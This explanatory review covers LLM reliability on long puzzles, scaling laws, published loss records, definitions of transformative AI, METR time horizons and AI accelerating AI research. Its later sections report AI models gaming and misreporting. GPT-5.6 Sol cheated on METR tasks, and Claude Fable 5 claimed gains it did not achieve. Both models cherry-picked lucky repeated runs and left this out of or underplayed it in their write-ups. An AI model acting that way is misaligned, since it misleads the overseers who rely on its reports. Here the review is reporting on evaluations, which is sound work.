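In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro gave valid solutions about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded, and no model solved the hardest level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

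Utsho and colleagues take the abrupt failures as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expect real algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. This inference is weak because a constant error rate can also produce a sharp drop. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks less than 2%. The tested models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

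Long chains become much more reliable when a system corrects errors as it goes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system, MAKER, asks for each move in a separate request, so earlier moves cannot clutter the context. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it discards responses with warning signs such as the wrong format. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins the vote with probability

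1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k = 3, the chance of a flawless run is about 34%. Raising k to 4 brings it to 99%. LeCun's formula still applies, but extra votes reduce the remaining error rate so quickly that much longer tasks need only slightly larger margins. The result doesn't show that one model could do this in a single chain. The researchers also decided in advance how to divide the task.

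As with the chess models, voting fails when a wrong answer is the most likely one. If p is 40%, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10, so more votes reduce accuracy. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping. They gave models the winning strategy but no tools. With voting on single moves, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, because at that size it consistently got a few positions wrong.

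Their method, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree, so that a bad move can lead to a visible contradiction. The system also combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 or 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. In Apple's tests, models had collapsed on puzzles with as few as four of each colour, which take 24 moves. Different models made errors at largely different positions, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the individual models rather than the puzzle.

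## How does performance change with scale?

Newer models get further through the same long tasks, and training larger models on more data has been the most dependable way to produce better ones. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's log-perplexity, or loss, to its size, data or training compute. Developers can use these formulas to predict the loss fairly accurately before training a model, but predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder.

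### The first scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers of many sizes and found that each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%, since their exponent of 0.05 multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, mattered much less than its size.

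A developer with more compute can train a larger model or train on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of different lengths.

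Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives

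L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the compute and gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.066 + 0.134 ≈ 1.89. Doubling both again gives 1.85. Each quadrupling of compute therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The formula also shows why the balance between parameters and training tokens matters. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model used roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, but it had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most benchmarks too.

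In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the paper's charts and found that the published values fitted it poorly. Their corrected fit puts E at about 1.82 and Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, which falls to 1.94 if parameters and training tokens are both doubled. The correction supports Hoffmann's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. However, it implies that unlimited scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.16, compared with 0.25 under the published fit.

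Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's sample used 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. By the published fit, a model of that size could never reach a loss below 2.11, however much data it was trained on.

### OpenAI's record of loss

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their models' losses. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

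| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing notable mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences add up over a long text. By the compression argument, 1,000 tokens of this code would take about 1,310 bits to store with GPT-4 and about 1,100 with the newest of the three.

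The decline has been very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

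Scaling laws alone give no reason to expect this acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, Hoffmann's formula implies that loss falls by slightly less each year. The acceleration therefore suggests that compute started growing faster, training methods improved, or the measurement is flawed.

### Is the acceleration real?

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code set is small. Most outsiders also can't inspect the data.

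Code is also only one kind of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Raising that share would probably lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if the model became no better at predicting novels or medical notes. OpenAI concedes that predicting code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

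Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause another problem. Suppose the negative log probabilities for a whole file add up to 90. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 100 tokens, but 0.94 if it splits the file into 96 longer tokens, even though the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the record may not correct for this. An uncorrected change to longer tokens would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and so exaggerate the contrast between the two periods. It would not explain a fall among the 2026 models unless the tokenizer changed again.

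*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) proposes adjusting scores for the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Microsoft's own MAI-2 Base needed neither adjustment because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested it on the same held-out code and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This result makes it less likely that the recent scores merely reflect OpenAI's familiarity with its own code.

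The best evidence that the acceleration is not an artefact comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now its chief science officer, published the company's losses. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because Anthropic uses different data and units. The losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's acceleration was milder than OpenAI's and its last model is unreleased, but the speed-up occurred in the same year on a different test.

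Nobody knows the lowest loss possible on OpenAI's code, so it is unclear how much of the avoidable loss the improvement removed. If that floor is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half. If it is 0.3, the same step removed about a quarter. The two fits to Hoffmann's experiments give floors that differ by 0.13, so this uncertainty is not unique to OpenAI's code. A floor can't explain the acceleration, however, because a model approaching it would improve more slowly.

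OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a little to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of the investment explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and spare compute almost at once.

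If gw is right, the steep slope partly reflects catching up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. The slope could stay steep if better methods are arriving faster. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI plotted it only against dates.

### Why loss does not determine ability

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models became far more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though the underlying base models improved little. Most of that progress came from chains of thought and from training done after the base model was built, neither of which lowers the base model's loss.

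The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved with almost no change in loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at a loss of about 0.279.

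Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability but not an upper one. A good base model usually has at least a certain level of ability, and later training can add a great deal more. This matters for policy because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

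Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model that customers pay for. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's point that changes such as a different learning-rate schedule or a text-diffusion objective could have this effect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

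A faster fall in loss has not brought an equally large acceleration in measured ability either. On Epoch AI's own version of the index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, a period when loss was nearly flat. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the index had not accelerated as much as the loss. Anthropic's version rose quickly in 2026, from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 186.3 for an unreleased model in November, but comparing released models with unreleased ones exaggerates the pace.

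### Do abilities appear suddenly?

As models get larger, their abilities can change abruptly even while their loss falls smoothly. The largest GPT-3 model answered about 80% of three-digit addition problems correctly, but the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

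Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. For example, researchers might count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task is scored without partial credit, a model's accuracy per token can rise steadily with scale while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic became a gradual improvement. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

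Scoring may not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) plots ability against loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used scores that change smoothly.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, it remains hard to predict how well a model will do on tasks that require a fully correct answer. An incomplete proof does not establish its result, and a nearly correct program may be useless. To forecast success on such tasks from the smooth curve, a researcher would need to know roughly how many steps each task has and how accurate the model will be on each step. Such forecasts are sometimes possible. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from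 models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

Nobody seems to have predicted that models would become able to do research mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model has already reached 0.732. If METR's later rate continued, a model would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that one. Mowshowitz cautions that the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematical ability, because nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

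### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and less settled. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

success = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and b is 1. It reaches 33% after 1,000 hours, 45% after 10,000 and 57% after 100,000. Further training can then add only about 3 percentage points.

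Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices change the ceiling while others only change how quickly the model approaches it. They also predicted the later results of training runs, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours, by extending curves from the early part of each run. The ceiling applies only to one set of problems and one training recipe, not to reinforcement learning in general. The curriculum experiments described earlier suggest that a better choice of problems can allow further progress.

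Training budgets may also limit progress. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that recent progress was fast partly because reinforcement learning grew from a small share of training compute to about the same size as pretraining. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the pretraining budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and adds 82%, and a third would multiply the total by 5.5. On this view, the boost happens once and moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The argument assumes that the methods don't improve much.

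Models can also use more compute when they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics contest rising fairly steadily each time it multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning or for answering, but the charts did not give the amounts. Brown and colleagues' experiments with repeated sampling offer more detail. They found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer often follows

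share solved ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. Drawing this curve through DeepSeek-Coder-V2's results on software problems, 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, gives a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. With 1,000 attempts per problem, it would predict about 65%. The returns shrink, but they continue well beyond the first few attempts.

Giving a model more compute while it answers can sometimes replace using a larger model. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that on problems a small model could already sometimes solve, this extra compute could let it outperform a model 14 times larger, with total compute held equal. On the hardest problems, using the compute for more pretraining worked better.

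Developers introduced the different kinds of scaling together, so it is difficult to measure how much each has contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time developers increased reinforcement learning, began training models to produce reasoning tokens, and spent more compute on answers. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight trend. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

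### Is there enough text?

Scaling by Hoffmann's formula requires more data as well as more parameters. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for training on some of the text more than once. They put the true figure between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The small model in the Commission's sample already used 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

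The shortage depends heavily on how developers spend their compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 18 trillion tokens at that ratio. Developers reach the limit much sooner because they prefer training smaller models on more text.

Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote, but this can degrade them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each language model in a series on the output of the previous one. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this degradation model collapse.

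When each model is trained on the previous model's output, sampling alone is enough to start a loss of breadth. Suppose one sentence in a collection of 1,000 mentions a rare bird. If a model learns these proportions exactly and generates 1,000 new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. The next model, trained only on the new sentences, can't recover the mention. Rare material disappears first, so average quality may seem to improve early on. This loss resembles mode collapse in GANs, but it builds up over generations of models and can happen even when each one is trained well.

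Models trained on earlier models' output can get worse with each generation, a failure called model collapse, when each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added the synthetic data to the original human data, and their models did not collapse. This is closer to what developers do, since they rarely delete their old data.

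A verifier also helps, because it adds information that the model's unfiltered output lacks. A proof checker, for example, does this by rejecting wrong proofs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on this filtering, which may explain why mathematics and programming have benefited most. History and fiction have few comparable checks, and even a perfect checker doesn't ensure variety, because a model can earn rewards by repeating one kind of correct answer. Model collapse is therefore a serious problem for careless training but not a general limit on synthetic data.

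### Chips, power and money

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers did this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before.

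Even so, that cost growth is hard to sustain. If costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed by one costing about $43 billion in three years and $150 billion a year after that. Power is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use. Epoch AI still expects these trends to continue through 2030.

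Hoffmann's formula can estimate roughly how much such growth would lower the loss if methods stayed the same. Four years of fivefold growth a year would multiply compute by 625, enough to train a model with 25 times Chinchilla's parameters on 25 times as many tokens. The predicted loss falls from 1.94 to 1.78. Whether that reduction is worth the money depends on what new abilities come with it, which the formula doesn't predict.

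### More compute or better methods?

A developer can also lower the loss without using more compute, for example with cleaner data or a better network design. Researchers measure these gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually clear example of faster training without larger machines, because volunteers compete to train a small language model to the same standard on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. But techniques that speed up a small model don't always work for a large one, so this rate may not apply to frontier models.

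For larger models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three fairly similar estimates of yearly efficiency gains. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 3 times, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4.

If the gains in compute and efficiency are independent, they multiply. The table assumes a threefold gain in efficiency and shows how long it would take to reach the equivalent of four times the compute, which is enough to double both model size and training data in Hoffmann's formula.

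| Source of growth | Gain per year | Time to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency alone | 3× | 15 months |
| Compute alone | 5× | 10 months |
| Both | 15× | 6 months |

Other estimates of efficiency are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong discussion, considers how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. One commenter calculates that cost fell 16- to 26-fold a year at some levels, but thinks these figures overstate the progress. Matching an earlier model is probably easier than reaching a new level, because developers can copy published methods and sometimes train on the earlier model's output. Such figures are therefore better evidence of how fast competitors can catch up than of how fast the best models improve.

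Efficiency appears to have become the larger factor at Anthropic. McCandlish, now the company's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2024 methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

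Chips are still important. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as the training of larger models, so the two rates in the table are probably not independent.

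## What counts as transformative capability, and how close are present systems?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but no level of loss marks the point at which AI becomes "transformative". That term describes AI's effect on society, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do. People who agree about the abilities of current models can therefore still disagree about how close those models are to being transformative.

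### Definitions by effect

Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, popularised the term "transformative AI" in a 2016 essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and listed three ways to qualify:

- AI does all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
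- AI can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at a similar cost to people.
- Some other technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition.

The test based on jobs and wages is really about ability and price, so AI could pass it before anyone had lost a job.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes three levels of societal change from AI, all practically irreversible. "Narrowly transformative" AI mainly changes one sector, such as warfare or education. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This highest level corresponds to what Karnofsky simply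 calls "transformative" AI.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki calls the present abilities of OpenAI's models in mathematics and cybersecurity transformative. That description best fits the lowest of the three levels. Models that settle famous open problems have probably changed mathematics permanently, but that does not imply a comparable change in farming or medicine.

Other definitions are based on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Growth of 3% a year doubles the economy in about 23 years, while 30% doubles it in less than three. Because Cotra's definition assumes wide use, slow adoption doesn't disqualify a system.

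### Definitions by ability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI does as well as the top 10%. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging", one level below competent. Their scale measures what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

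*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It divides cognitive ability into ten equally weighted areas and gives GPT-5 a total of about 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The total can hide a serious gap, since a system that was perfect in nine areas but could not remember yesterday's work would score 90%.

The table shows how three invented systems could meet one definition and fail another.

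| System | Karnofsky | Tenfold growth | OpenAI's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops cheap fusion power unaided but can do nothing else | Yes, if cheap energy drives a large enough transition | Unclear | No |
| Outperforms people at most jobs but costs $5,000 an hour | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Outperforms people at 60% of paid work, at human cost, and can't do the rest | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

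The last system fails the growth test because of the work it can't do. Suppose it did its 60% for free, and everyone moved to the remaining 40%. If the economy still needed both kinds of work in the same proportions, output would rise at most 2.5-fold. Spread over 20 years, that adds less than 5 percentage points to annual growth, far short of 30%. Growth could be higher if the system also sped up science, or if people could replace some of the work it can't do with work it can.

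### How long a task can models complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluator METR, introduced a widely used measure of ability called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can work on its own, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it much faster than people.

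According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. This does not mean that every 12-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

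*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimated time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, with a doubling about every five months. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, but even the ends of that range imply a doubling every 3.5 to 5.6 months, so the trend is much better established than the figure for any one model.

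The intervals widen when models solve the hardest tasks, because there are too few failures to estimate the limit of their ability. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few programmers can take weeks away from their jobs.

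METR now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It had a further problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports three estimates, which depend on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
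|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can score. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, explains in a note for METR (2026) that this probably makes models look more capable than they are. Any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so developers train models heavily on similar tasks. METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid the problem entirely.

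Human reviewers are stricter than automatic tests. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests.

Horizons also vary so much between kinds of work that one measured on software can't be applied to other work. In an earlier follow-up study, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, partly because of the models' poor visual perception. Computer use has improved since then. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

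Even within software, a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a day of an employee's work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, whereas an experienced employee draws on past conversations and knowledge of the code. Some jobs also need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon.

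### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Greater ability could have the largest consequences in AI research itself, because better models could help build still better ones. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this, and METR published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

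The main quantitative finding, according to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

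METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that other explanations, such as a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough, might have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If contributions add up and the pace has exactly doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old rate.

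Other evidence from Anthropic points the same way but is harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. This assumes the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

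Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning about causes because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

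METR's report, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists ways METR could be wrong. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, and its rate of progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If a normal rate for those years would have been 20% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and METR may have given this too little weight.

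The finding nevertheless surprised people who had expected less, including METR's own team. Anthropic had set its threshold for stricter safeguards at two years of progress in one year, and said in August that its models had not reached it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

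### Can agents do the research alone?

Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, with people still in charge. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Two other 2026 studies tested what agents can do without a researcher.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The experiment was based on a recent paper that neither model had seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

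Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and the part that followed the rules achieved 15% when compared at equal running time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of lucky results, which can make a worthless method look good. For example, if scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

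Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra started from a partial version of SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The difficulty therefore lay in implementing the idea as well as inventing it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no single score to improve. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

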